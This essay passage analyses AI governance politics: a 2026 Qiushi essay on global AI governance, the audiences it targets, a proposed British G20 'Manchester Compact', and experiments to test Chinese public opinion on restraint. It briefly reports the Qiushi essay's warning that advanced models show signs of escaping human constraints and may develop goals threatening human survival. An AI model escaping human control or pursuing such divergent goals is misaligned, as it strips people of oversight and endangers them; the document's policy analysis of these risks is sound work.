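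### Whom the *Qiushi* essay addresses

The Party's own warnings can change what people think about AI and what they feel free to say about it. In the *Qiushi* essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

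The warning is one sentence in a long essay and comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan also complains that "individual countries" keep imposing export controls, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The essay calls for AI to stay under human control but also for room to innovate.

Qing Yuan's essay was most likely read by Party officials, because *Qiushi* exists largely to explain the leadership's thinking to them. Qing Yuan presents it as an explanation of a speech Xi gave in July. If the aim was to prepare officials for tighter rules, the essay would count as a cue to insiders, and Weeks's theory suggests that insiders are the audience that matters most.

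Foreign governments may have been another audience. The essay came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and its complaint about export controls reads like a message to Washington. *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* argues that a Chinese campaign can serve several purposes at once, including signaling to foreigners.

Few ordinary people read *Qiushi*, so by John Zaller's reasoning the essay alone should hardly change public opinion. But the magazine's editors later published a shorter version online, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). It keeps the sentence about survival but drops the complaint about export controls and all of the proposals. Its readers learn about the danger without the usual criticism of other countries, so this version comes close to framing AI purely as a shared danger.

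Other officials gave a different impression that autumn. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks and put threats to political security first, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Chen didn't mention human extinction, but also reports that a new Chinese safety framework warned that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, describes policymakers who were already preparing for some of the risks that American researchers feared. So the *Qiushi* essay used stronger words for a concern the government already had, but the government saw social order as more urgent.

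### Can other countries press the two powers?

People outside the United States and China have less to gain from the AI race and, in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, favoured international rules more strongly. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation. Across all seven countries, that preference was strongest for military AI.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has proposed such rules. On November 30, 2026, his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would keep humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, but the announcement didn't include a limit on the pace of development.

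British voters who reward Burnham for seeking the compact have no way to punish Trump or Xi for refusing it. The G20 works by consensus, so either leader could block the compact. The United States has already asked the group not to govern AI. If other countries went ahead without the United States and China, the compact would mostly bind governments whose companies don't build the most powerful models.

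Even so, pressure from abroad has mattered before. Protests abroad as well as at home helped persuade Eisenhower to prioritize a nuclear test ban, and some Americans seem to have taken cues from foreign leaders who opposed the Iraq War. Burnham might similarly influence Democrats who distrust Trump's account of the race, but he would probably have less influence on Republicans.

Developing countries may have more influence on Beijing than Britain does, because China presents itself as their champion. Qing Yuan accuses rich countries of shutting developing countries out of AI and praises a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. If Brazil and South Africa used that body to ask for limits on the most powerful models, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the request as an American attempt to hold China back. But Brazil and South Africa may prefer to ask for computing power and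 training, which Qing Yuan says international cooperation should provide. They would then be pushing China to spread AI faster.

### Evidence that Chinese opinion helps or blocks restraint

A survey experiment could test what kind of agreement the Chinese public would accept by describing the same joint slowdown as Xi's initiative, a United Nations proposal or a response to American chip controls. If support fell only for the last version, the public would be objecting to American pressure rather than to restraint. List experiments could check whether respondents gave their real views.

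The government's behavior would be better evidence of whether public opinion matters. Suppose details of a possible agreement leaked and nationalists attacked it online. If censors removed the attacks and the talks continued, Xi probably wanted the agreement and could manage the opposition. If Beijing let the anger spread and then withdrew, public opinion might have blocked the agreement, or Xi might have wanted an excuse to leave. If the agreement failed even though censors had tried to quiet the anger, that would be much stronger evidence that the public had blocked it.

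Evidence that Chinese public opinion helps restraint would be a case where officials gave way on something they had planned to do. If a serious AI accident in China angered the public, and the government then limited a technology it had been promoting, the public would probably deserve some of the credit. A new rule that followed only more essays in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* would suggest that officials had decided for themselves.
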